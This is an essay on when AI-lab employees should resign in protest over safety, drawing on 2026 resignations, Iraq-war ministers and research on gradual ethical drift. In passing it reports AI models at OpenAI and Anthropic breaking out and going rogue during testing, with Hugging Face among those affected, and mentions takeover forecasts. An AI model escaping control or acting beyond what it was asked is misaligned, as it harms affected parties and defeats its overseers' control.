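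These dates are not settled. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could take over software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. At that point, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's figures three months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of reactions, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, but also includes a section on the many sceptics. An employee who set a leaving date in August would have had good reason to reconsider it by mid-November.

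### Leaving now or staying for a decisive moment

*Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum post, urges everyone at the leading AI companies to quit at once. One commenter thought it more likely than not that AI would kill everyone, but still argued for staying. The commenter wrote that a replacement would probably be almost as good at advancing AI and would care far less about the danger, so it was better to stay and be ready for the day when many employees press their bosses to pause.

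The argument that a less worried person would replace whoever resigns has some force, especially for someone whose skills are common. It lowers the value of leaving now, since the company would lose a cautious researcher and soon have a new one. But the argument would be just as true the day after a clear breach. If someone who finds it decisive today can't say what would make it less decisive then, they probably wouldn't resign then either, which weakens the case for waiting.

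The hope of a decisive moment is harder to dismiss. A group that threatens to leave together can put much more pressure on a company than its members could by leaving one at a time, but it can form only if enough worried people are still there, and each early departure leaves fewer of them. In the same discussion, another commenter thought that a strike now would just get people fired, but that one might achieve something in a year or two. Someone replied that a year or two "might be a little late". The moment can also pass without anyone acting if each member of the group is waiting for some of the others to move first. An employee who stays for this reason should at least know who else is doing the same, and roughly what they are all waiting for.

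One argument for leaving now is that a researcher who resigns today can spend the coming months explaining the danger to journalists and legislators, while someone who waits may have only a few weeks to be useful. Leaving also ends any harm their own work does, and it removes the risk that they will lose their nerve later or loosen their standards as they settle in. The main objection is that a resignation over a general worry gives outsiders little to check, though the person can still testify later.

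The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that reversibility is a matter of degree. A well-known researcher whom several companies want to hire can undo much of a resignation, but someone whose visa or specialism ties them to one employer can't. That person has more to gain from waiting, if they trust themselves to act later. The same post says delay can be better than acting now only if the person expects to make a better decision later or expects the action to do more good then. A worried employee can hope for both, but should be able to say what they expect to learn and roughly when.

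### Where the rule misleads

Nobody can measure how much good a resignation does, especially before it happens. The 66 percent figure looks precise only because the inputs are round numbers. If leaving now is worth 8 instead of 10, the follow-through needed falls to 43 percent, and if it is worth 12, it rises to 88 percent. No one could tell whether the true value is 8 or 12. An employee who wants to stay, or who is exhausted and wants to leave, can therefore find plausible numbers to support that choice.

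The inputs also depend on each other. An employee who thinks a breach is unlikely presumably thinks the company is fairly responsible, so a warning about the company today should be worth less. If they lower *p* and leave *L* at 10, then under the rule they should resign because they trust the company. Follow-through may also vary with the breach, since people are surely more likely to leave over a flagrant act than over one their colleagues can explain away. A single value of *f* therefore doesn't show how likely they are to leave in the cases that matter most.

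The assumption that staying on after a breach has zero value matters less. If the employee would still do 3 units of good by staying, the follow-through needed falls only to 62 percent. If staying would do 5 units of harm, perhaps by reassuring outsiders, the follow-through needed rises to 70 percent.

A more serious omission is the option to leave later without a breach. If resigning after an uneventful year would still be worth 8, waiting is worth 16.6 instead of 13.1 to someone sure to take whichever course is best. But the employee can repeat this calculation every year, and each time find a good reason to stay a little longer. Using the option also means resigning when nothing in particular has happened, which is probably harder than resigning over a clear breach.

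The rule also counts only consequences. Some people would leave because they think it wrong to help build the technology, whatever their replacement would do, and for them no value of *w* or *B* can outweigh that reason. When a commenter complained that the appeal in *Do you work at an AI lab?* was moral rather than practical, the reply was that it was a moral appeal meant to have a practical outcome.

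## What early and late resignations achieved

Past cases are the best evidence on how much more a resignation achieves after a clear breach than before one, but timing is only one of many things that could explain each outcome. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic without having seen it compromise on safety. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a contract he had expected for months. Others left well after the event that troubled them. Ministers and officials have faced the same choice, some long enough ago that historians can trace what followed.

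### Before a breach: Jacob Coxon

The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon, 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that most earlier criticism of this kind had targeted OpenAI.

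Coxon's announcement reached far more people than any earlier one. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that it passed 100 million views within days, and paddo put the total at 169 million by 13 September. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so all three posts had fewer readers than views.

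Several of Coxon's colleagues then confirmed parts of what he had said, and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

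These replies may have been as persuasive as the resignation. The head of the company's alignment research was harder for a sceptic to dismiss than a man who had been there for four months. Coxon's departure gave his colleagues an occasion to say publicly what they already believed, and made their statements news. But none of them said that the company had broken a rule.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also partly sided with Coxon. He said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and then, as paddo points out, published a plan to keep building. His response shows a weakness of resigning before a breach. Coxon had accused Anthropic of being in a dangerous race rather than of any particular act, so Amodei could accept most of the criticism without admitting to anything or promising to fix anything. If Coxon had accused the company of skipping a test it had promised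 to run, Amodei would have had to say whether it ran the test.

Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. The article describes this as reviving a push for a federal safety law, so Coxon seems to have sped up an effort already under way.

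By December the results were mixed. Bernie Sanders introduced his promised bill with Congressman Greg Casar in September, but it had not become law by November, according to Reason magazine. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the city's council speaker, Julie Menin, had asked Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, as the council considered a package of AI bills. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in October and that the November midterm elections favoured candidates who back AI regulation.

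It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. He plainly prompted the invitation to testify, and probably his colleagues' statements. But the election involved many other issues, and many people presumably shaped the accord between six companies and the White House. Amodei also called for slowing the development of the most advanced models and said Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators, a plan that OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed. However, Anthropic had already proposed a collective industry slowdown in June, three months before Coxon left.

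There is less evidence that either company changed course. Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Anthropic went ahead with its plan to sell shares to the public and faced accusations of recklessness as it did so in late November. If Coxon had stayed until then, he might have had something more specific to report, or he might have seen nothing and become a little more used to the place.

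### Why so many people saw it

Leaving early does not always work. Sharma also left Anthropic before any clear breach, only seven months earlier and from a more senior safety job, but reached about a hundredth of the audience. Whether the company had already broken a promise can't explain the difference, because neither resignation followed a clear breach.

The public mood had changed between the two. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, most people were still marvelling at ChatGPT, and data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, were not a political issue. Lichtenberg reports that opinion on data centres turned from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Two other polls found that at least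 71 percent opposed having one nearby, a larger share than opposes a nuclear plant.

This explanation is incomplete because the polls show only that many people were ready to think badly of AI companies, not that they were ready to believe Coxon's particular claim. Much of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity bills, which worried 77 percent of those surveyed, and people can be angry about their bills without fearing extinction.

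The summer's break-outs by models at OpenAI and Anthropic bear on that claim more directly. *AISN #78* (2026), a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, describes how they came to light in July, the same month as nationwide protests against data centres. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Readers had to imagine what Sharma meant when he wrote that the world was in peril, but by September they had read about models doing things that nobody had asked them to do.

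The incidents also led to an open letter in July, in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By September it had more than 1,300 signatories. Coxon was therefore adding to an appeal that many of his more senior colleagues had already signed, which made it harder to dismiss him as an eccentric. By Lichtenberg's account, the letter from over a thousand people who kept their jobs got less attention than one person who quit. This is only a rough comparison between speaking out and quitting, because a request for policy tools is also less newsworthy than a warning that everyone might die.

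Presentation probably helped too. Coxon opened by saying that he had resigned that day and that the companies were "gambling with our lives", while Sharma's letter ran to two pages with footnotes. Coxon spoke to Axios the day after he posted, so reporters had more details, including the equity he had given up, while the story was still new. It is not clear whether he planned this with anyone, but another person could plan it.

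Part of the reach may have had no good reason. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how fears can spread through what they called availability cascades. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind. When someone voices a fear and others repeat it, examples come to mind more easily, so more people find the fear plausible and repeat it in turn. Some also join in because everyone around them seems worried and they don't want to look foolish or callous. The belief can spread widely without anyone learning anything new about the danger.

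A related idea, the information cascade, shows how this can happen even among people who reason carefully. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse a warning. Each has a private hunch that is right 60 percent of the time, and each can see what the others did before them. If the first two people endorse the warning, the third should endorse it too, even if their own hunch is that it is false, because two hunches outweigh one. The same applies to everyone after them, so a thousand endorsements contain only as much information as the first two. If the warning is false, there is a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two people both get it wrong and everyone else follows them.

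Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma or Hinton. The replies from Hubinger and Marks deserve more weight than the other replies because they drew on first-hand knowledge. A senator who called the risk scary two days later had probably learned of it from the same posts as everyone else.

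*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after the post, and that AI chief executives' calls for a slowdown then increased it further. If Amodei had ignored Coxon, the episode might have ended sooner.

Coxon's timing may still have mattered a great deal, but mainly because of how ready the public was to listen, and much less because of Anthropic's conduct. An employee who delays can be waiting for the company to do something wrong or for people to start listening, and these can happen at quite different times. Waiting for an audience is easier, because an employee can follow the public mood in the newspapers, while a breach may stay hidden. But it gives outsiders nothing more to check, and it offers an easy excuse to keep putting off resignation, since next month's audience might always be better.

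### At the breach: Alex Turner

Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In early 2026, after federal agents shot and killed two people in Minneapolis, he began trying to persuade Google to stop supplying the immigration agencies. His campaign widened in February, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, which would rule out special limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) says he realised that month that Google would probably sign an agreement on those terms. He considered leaving, but stayed to try to prevent it.

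He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would care about losing a few people it could not replace. He also distrusted large coalitions, because the chief executive could offer the more senior members a retention bonus of, say, $15 million, and the rest would lose heart. So he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whose departure he thought would be a disaster for the company.

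Within a day or two, Turner and some friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop the deal. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon for punishing its refusal, outside experts submitted a brief supporting Anthropic, and Turner recruited eight of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind, as well as Dean. Turner's 25-page proposal would have required human control over each use of force and barred the use of AI to profile people not already under investigation. A seven-member body of senior staff would have advised on contracts, and if executives overruled it, the company's AI staff would have learned of this in a yearly report. Dean did not take up the idea of leading this body. Demis Hassabis sent the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never answered Turner.

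On 18 March the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered that the company had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested, and a former official said the Google signatures on the brief had added to their doubts. Turner claims some credit for this reluctance, which seems fair. If he had resigned in February, he could not have gathered those signatures from inside or had lunch with Dean.

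News of the deal came out on 27 April. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 at night. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Google not to accept such terms. The contract allowed "any lawful government purpose". It said Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considers that wording non-binding, and Google had no right to veto the government's decisions. He left on 9 June and published his account in July.

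Waiting gave him a much stronger complaint than he would have had in February. Then, he could only have said that Google was likely to break with its 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, and senior managers were assuring him that it wouldn't. By July the contract existed, reporters had described its terms, and he could show that he had raised the matter internally, through the petition and with Dean and Hassabis, before giving up. He had also worked out a set of contract terms, which he published for any AI company to use.

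His resignation came after Google had signed the contract, so it could inform people about the deal but not prevent it. It also did not start a walkout. In July he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, though more resignations came to light later. The essay appeared more than two months after the news of the contract, so many readers will have read it as an account of a past event.

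He might have achieved more by resigning publicly in March, when the Pentagon was hesitating and the officials were worried about exactly this kind of dissent. But he reckoned that Google would barely notice the loss of one research scientist, and he would have given up his chance with Dean, which he considered a long shot worth taking. He also chose not to speak to reporters during the campaign, out of fairness to colleagues like Dean, which ruled out criticising the negotiations publicly while keeping his job. His choice looks reasonable given what he knew, even though it failed.

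Google's Project Maven contract suggests that resignations can still help after a company has signed a deal. Google was already well into helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage when thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and about a dozen resigned. In 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The resignations seem to have helped even after the breach because Google would soon have had to decide about renewal anyway, though how much they added to the petition's effect is unknown. If nobody will be able to reverse a breach, it is better to resign while the company is still deciding.

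Most of what we know about the campaign comes from Turner. He acknowledges that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations, though the newspaper reports support his account of the main events. He also thinks success might have changed little, because the Pentagon would have refused his terms and Elon Musk's company xAI would have supplied its AI instead. The most he could have hoped for was that Google would walk away and make it easier for others to refuse.

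The essay may have affected recruitment. One young engineer commented that working at Google DeepMind had been a long-standing dream "till now". A company that competes for a small number of researchers would notice if enough people felt this way, but a single comment can't show that they do.

### After the breach

When David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing had been in the news since July. He cited that failure in his essay. According to *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, a news story reposted by LampLighter (2026), he wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, and that its work now needed "something much closer to perfection the first time". He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection, so that an ordinary human mistake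 doesn't lead to disaster.

Robinson did not need to convince anyone that something had gone wrong, so he could go straight to the cause and the remedy, with the authority of someone who had worked on a dozen launches. But he was joining what the same story called a "growing chorus", which makes it hard to trace any result to his essay in particular, even if it influenced many people.

A late departure can also be impossible to interpret. Jeff Dean left Google in the summer, about three months after the Pentagon deal, to found a start-up with colleagues who said they wanted the fun and freedom of it. Turner welcomed the news but noted that no public information connected it to the contract. If Dean did object to the deal, outsiders couldn't tell from his departure, as they could have if he had left the same week and said why.

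### Ministers and officials

Two British ministers had to decide whether to resign over the invasion of Iraq. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary who was then Leader of the House of Commons, resigned on 17 March 2003, three days before the invasion began. He told the Commons that he could not back a war without international agreement or public support at home, and that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense. Some members broke with custom and applauded.

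The resignation speech was one of the best received in modern British politics, and it came at the last moment when Parliament could have stopped the war, but it changed only a few votes. The Commons approved the war the next day by 412 votes to 149. On a separate motion that the case for war was unproven, 139 Labour members voted against their government. About 120 had done so on a similar motion three weeks earlier, so the rebellion grew by at most about 20. Some of those members would have joined anyway, because Britain had failed to get a second United Nations resolution.

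Cook's speech became more valuable in 2004, when the American-led survey of Iraq's weapons programmes found no stockpiles. It was a dated public record that a well-informed minister had doubted the main argument for war before the war started. A resignation before a breach can work as a prediction in this way. The person loses some credibility at first, because nobody can check the prediction, and benefits only if it turns out to be right. Coxon has made a similar prediction about racing and cutting corners, but with AI there may be much less time for events to prove it right.

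Clare Short, the international development secretary, had gone further than Cook before the war. On 9 March she called Tony Blair's policy "reckless" in a radio interview and said she would resign if Britain went to war without United Nations authority. When it did, she stayed and voted with the government, saying she wanted to help rebuild Iraq. She resigned on 12 May, saying Blair had broken his promises about the United Nations' role in rebuilding the country.

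Clare Short's complaint in May 2003 was specific and drew on firsthand knowledge, but it had less effect than Robin Cook's speech, and much of the commentary was about why she had not resigned in March. She had in effect announced a red line and then failed to act on it, so people had reason to discount her next statement. Her timing was also unlucky, since Baghdad had fallen a month earlier and public support for the Iraq war had risen. These two explanations fit the facts about equally well. She had stayed in the hope of influencing reconstruction, but by her own account she didn't get that influence.

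A third resignation over Iraq attracted little attention at first. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, left in the same week as Cook because she believed the invasion was unlawful. Her resignation letter came out two years later. One passage, which the government had tried to withhold, showed that the attorney general had changed his advice shortly before the war. Cook had the larger audience in 2003, but this passage gave outsiders new information about how the government had reached its decision, and it became important evidence in the argument over the war's legality.

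In April 1980 Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, opposed President Jimmy Carter's plan to rescue American hostages from Tehran by force. Three days before the raid, he gave Carter his resignation and said he would leave whether or not the raid succeeded. It failed, eight servicemen died, and the White House announced his departure four days later. Because he had resigned beforehand, nobody could fairly accuse him of distancing himself from a failure, which is a risk of resigning late. But he had to keep his decision secret until the raid was over to avoid endangering the people involved, so it put no public pressure on Carter when that might have mattered. An AI researcher who objects to a confidential project could be in much the same position.

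General Harold K. Johnson, the US Army's chief of staff for much of the 1960s, is said to have been ready to resign because President Lyndon Johnson would not call up the reserves for the war in Vietnam. He stayed because he thought he could do more good in the job, but reportedly later called this a lapse of moral courage. The story rests on other people's recollections of what he said, which differ in their details. Even if the story is accurate, his regret doesn't show that resigning would have changed anything.

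In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior US officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970. Fewer than one in ten protested publicly when they left. Those who did rarely returned to high office, whereas British ministers who resigned on principle quite often did. Anthony Eden, for example, quit as foreign secretary in 1938 over the government's approach to Italy and later became prime minister. Part of the reason is that a British minister who resigns normally keeps a seat in Parliament, which provides a platform and allies, while an American official has no such seat.

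An AI researcher who resigns is in a position closer to the American official's. Most will have no institution to speak from once they leave, which is a reason to arrange a platform beforehand, whether they resign early or late. Some of the officials who left quietly probably had objections but said nothing because they wanted to work in government again.

In *The Corrective Effect of Ministerial Resignations on Government Popularity*, Torun Dewan and Keith Dowding (2005) studied British polling from 1945 to 1997. They found that scandals and blunders made governments less popular, and that the resignation of the minister concerned tended to repair the damage. Most of those ministers resigned because they were in trouble, so the result doesn't directly apply to people who leave in protest. But it suggests that the public can treat a departure as the end of a problem, which would be the opposite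 of what a protester wants.

*Listening to the Generals* (2013), a survey experiment by James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver, tested a situation closer to that of the colleagues who backed Coxon. Americans were about seven percentage points less likely to support a military intervention when told that senior military leaders opposed it. The leaders' opposition had this effect without anyone resigning. If public opinion about AI works the same way, a senior researcher who keeps the job and openly agrees with a critic may shift it noticeably. To find out what quitting adds, researchers would need to compare how people respond to the same warning from someone who had left and from someone who had stayed.

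### How much a handful of cases can tell

Coxon and Turner left at different times, but they also had different employers and complaints, announced their resignations differently, and left amid different news. Comparing them therefore can't isolate the effect of timing. Cook and Short are a better comparison because they sat in the same cabinet and objected to the same war, but public opinion shifted between Cook's resignation in March and Short's in May.

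The cases can still disprove some general claims. Coxon's case shows that a fairly junior employee can get worldwide attention without pointing to a clear breach. Turner's shows that someone can foresee a breach, wait for it and then leave because of it, which is evidence against the view that no one ever follows through. Cook's shows that a famous, well-timed and largely correct resignation can still fail to change the decision that prompted it.

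They are a much weaker guide to what the next person should expect. If one safety resignation in ten reaches 100 million views and the others reach 1 million, the average is about 11 million. If only one in 50 reaches 100 million, the average is about 3 million. In both cases a typical resignation reaches 1 million, and the average depends almost entirely on how often a resignation like Coxon's happens, which has been once so far. On 7 September, someone in his position who looked at Leike's and Sharma's resignations would have expected a few million views at best, and the decision to leave should be judged on that expectation.

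The cases people remember are also unrepresentative. This comparison includes Coxon because his post spread, and Cook because his speech was so good. It omits employees who resigned early with a similar warning and got a few hundred readers.

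## How standards drift in people who stay

Clare Short reacted to one large, public event, but an employee at an AI company is more likely to face a series of small ones. Suppose the company shortens a safety test to meet a launch date, then gives its safety team less computing power than it promised, then changes a "must" in its safety framework to a "should". Someone who would have left if all of this had happened on one day may accept it over two years. That is reasonable if they learned things in those years that justify the changes. Otherwise their standards have drifted, meaning they loosened gradually without new evidence.

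As their standards drift, employees become less likely to leave when a clear breach comes, which weakens the case for waiting until then. Because the drift is gradual, they may still believe they are as likely to leave as they were on their first day.

### Comparing with last month

People tend to judge a new decision against the previous one, which is usually the easiest to remember. The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick called this the induction mechanism. If last month's practice was acceptable and this month's is only slightly different, this month's seems acceptable too. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, gives an extreme example from the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. A soldier there was shocked when she first saw guards humiliating a prisoner. The next day she saw something worse, and then felt that "the day before was not so bad".

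Whether an employee leaves as a company's conduct gets worse can depend on what they compare it with. Suppose the conduct gets worse by one point a month, and the employee will leave once it is five points worse than in the month they use as a baseline. If that is the month they joined, they leave after five months. If it is always the previous month, the gap stays at one point and they never leave.

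Most people are probably somewhere in between. If an employee's sense of what is normal closes a tenth of the gap each month, the gap passes five points in month seven and they leave. If it closes a quarter, the gap never exceeds four points, and they stay however bad things get. But this second employee would still leave in month four if conduct worsened by two points a month. So people who have put up with a great deal can still be sincere when they say a sudden breach would make them quit.

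### Motivated reasoning

Most employees would also prefer to conclude that they can stay. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask whether they *can* believe a conclusion they like, but whether they *must* believe one they dislike. A small breach nearly always comes with an excuse people can believe, such as a tight deadline or a plan to run the full test next time.

Once people accept one excuse, they find it harder to reject the next. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James C. Thomson (1968) described this among the officials who led the United States into the Vietnam War. He had worked alongside them as a special assistant at the State Department from 1961 to 1964 and then for two years on the National Security Council staff, according to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave the article an award. He noticed that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake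 in it, which grows with every related decision. Someone might have talked a confident man out of the policy early on, but later he would have had to admit that a series of his decisions had been wrong.

If a safety researcher has approved three launches with shortened tests and wants to object to a fourth, they must either explain what is different this time or say that they were wrong the first three times.

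Thomson admitted to his own wishful thinking. In 1965 and 1966, after the bombing of North Vietnam had begun, he and other doubters kept expecting to "be in a conference in six months", mainly because they felt the war couldn't go on. An AI researcher can similarly keep expecting a safety law to pass soon.

### The effectiveness trap

Some of the officials Thomson knew kept opposing the war in private but stayed in their jobs. He blamed what he called the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable asset in Washington was his effectiveness, a mixture of training, style and connections, and the most damaging thing colleagues could whisper was that he was losing it. To keep it, he had to choose which issues to fight over, so he gave way on the present one in order to be effective on later ones. Resigning looked even worse than speaking up, because by staying he might at least prevent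 a few bad things.

This argument can be repeated indefinitely, because it doesn't depend on how bad the present issue is. There will always be a later issue, and influence the official uses today may be gone by then. A very bad decision can even make the argument feel stronger, since it suggests that worse ones are coming and that someone sensible should be there when they are made.

Suppose an objection made this month has a 10 percent chance of working, and each month of silence adds one percentage point to that chance. Waiting one more month always looks slightly better than speaking, so a person who decides month by month never speaks. They would stop waiting only if they knew which fight was the last, because they would then have no later fight to save their influence for. People in the middle of a war, or of a race to build a new technology, seldom know which fight is the last.

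The government also made its critics comfortable, which Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to be the official devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, and he presumably felt he had fought for what was right. The others felt they had given the opposing view a full hearing, and the war kept growing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's boss at the White House called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that this gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

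Officials who doubted the war were also useful for dealing with the public. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia, who had doubts himself, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations, answering critics' letters and meeting delegations of Quakers and clergymen. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to add a question mark to the title, but lost. A safety researcher whose employer often sends them to reassure worried outsiders may be in a similar position.

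Thomson was one man recalling a policy he had opposed, and he couldn't compare these officials with similar ones who had spoken out. He also allowed that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier, so the trap doesn't prove that staying is useless. An official in Ball's position may be slowing things down or may only be making everyone feel better, and he would probably find it hard to tell which.

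### Experiments on gradual misconduct

The best-known experiment on whether people accept misconduct more easily in small steps is no longer reliable. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) showed 76 people photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the truth. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected, but a random check on one round in ten could cost them $5 if they had approved a bad estimate.

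The jar always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52 percent of them and the abrupt group approved 24 percent.

In a second experiment, with 74 people, participants later estimated the money themselves and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the abrupt group. Even taken at face value, this difference does not clearly show that standards loosened. Nobody told participants the true amounts during these rounds, so someone who watched the estimates climb had some reason to think the jar was fuller than it looked.

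There is good reason to be cautious about the results. Francesca Gino later became a professor at Harvard Business School, where an internal investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the allegations, and the 2009 paper was not one of the four. Concerns about her work came partly from Zoé Ziani, who repeated an experiment from a 2014 paper Gino had co-written. *A post mortem on the Gino case* (2025) quotes Ziani as saying that she did not get the original result and found serious anomalies when she compared the two sets of data.

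Gino's collaborators have since used a website called Many Co-Authors to report what they know about the data in their joint papers. The entry for the 2009 paper says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that her co-author, Max Bazerman, never had the raw data. In February 2025 Bazerman added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, that it did not confirm the result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. One failed replication can't show that small steps never work on people, but the 52 and 24 percent figures are no longer sound evidence that they do.

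Work by other teams has held up better, although it concerns people's own cheating. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh and colleagues, reports four experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and took their winnings from an envelope. One group earned 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and the last earned $2.50 throughout. Hidden codes on the papers let the researchers see who had cheated.

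The group whose rewards rose gradually cheated at about double the rate of the others. In the final round, according to the researchers' figures quoted in Big Think, 60 percent of the gradual group cheated, compared with about 30 percent of the group that had earned nothing until then. Practice alone can't explain the difference, because the students who earned $2.50 throughout had just as many chances to cheat. But each group had roughly 24 students, so those percentages represent about 14 people and 7 people.

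Welsh's team thought that people excuse small offences more easily and then extend those excuses to larger ones, a process known as moral disengagement. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed two of the four experiments. In one, 92 people judged which side of a screen had more dots and could earn more by giving the wrong answer. When opportunities to cheat grew gradually, 26 percent ended up giving the better-paid answer every time, compared with 6.5 percent when the opportunities came suddenly at the end. The other experiment, with 207 people, showed the same pattern.

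The evidence about excuses is weaker. Everyone who cheated continuously had started before the researchers asked them whether such cheating was acceptable, so the excuses may have come after the cheating.

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, looked for a physical cause. Participants advised a partner on how many pennies were in a jar, and in some rounds they could earn more by exaggerating at the partner's expense. They exaggerated more as the rounds went on, while activity fell in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. According to Newser's *MRIs reveal how little lies snowball into bigger ones*, 55 people took part, 25 of them in a brain scanner. Tali Sharot, one of the researchers, compared the effect to no longer noticing a new perfume after a month.

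Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed the scanner data, and their results suggest that the change was easy to undo. About half of the 25 participants lied continuously when lying paid them at their partner's expense, but only 8 percent did when it cost them money, so they had evidently not become willing to lie regardless of the reward.

Dan Ariely co-wrote both of these papers. In 2021 a journal retracted a 2012 paper by Ariely, Gino, Bazerman and others because someone had fabricated the data in the experiment that Ariely contributed. He denies having done it. That case did not involve the penny-jar or dot experiments, but it is a reason to want results from other laboratories, and those are mixed. *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, a 2022 paper, reports an exploratory analysis in which dishonesty fell slightly over time. The researchers suggested that the difference might be due to payment,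 since they paid people for every correct trial and Garrett's team paid for one trial chosen at random.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, a 2017 paper led by Nils Köbis of VU Amsterdam, contradicts the slippery slope more directly. In four experiments, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had already done something mildly corrupt. Köbis suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up* that people may be reluctant to be corrupt repeatedly. *Crimes and misdemeanors*, also from the association, points out that some people react to a lapse by making up for it.

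Small steps sometimes lead people to cheat more than a sudden temptation would, but not reliably. All these studies also lasted about one session and involved small sums. An employee who stays at a worrying company is mostly watching what other people do, and the main experiment on people watching others was Gino and Bazerman's. For that situation, testimony like Thomson's is now better evidence than any laboratory study.

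### When breaches become rare

Standards can also become stricter without good reason. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people a series of 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers cut the share of blue dots from half to 6 percent, people began to call some purple dots blue. The same thing happened with threatening faces and research proposals. As unethical proposals became rare, people began to reject harmless ones as unethical. Warning people about the effect and paying them to resist it did not get rid of it.

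Other researchers have repeated the result for simple categories, but it depends on feedback. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that categories widen when nobody tells people whether their answers are right. When people do get this feedback, their categories tend to narrow, and they miss more of the rare cases. In searches for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, the share that people miss can rise from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent because the targets have become rarer.

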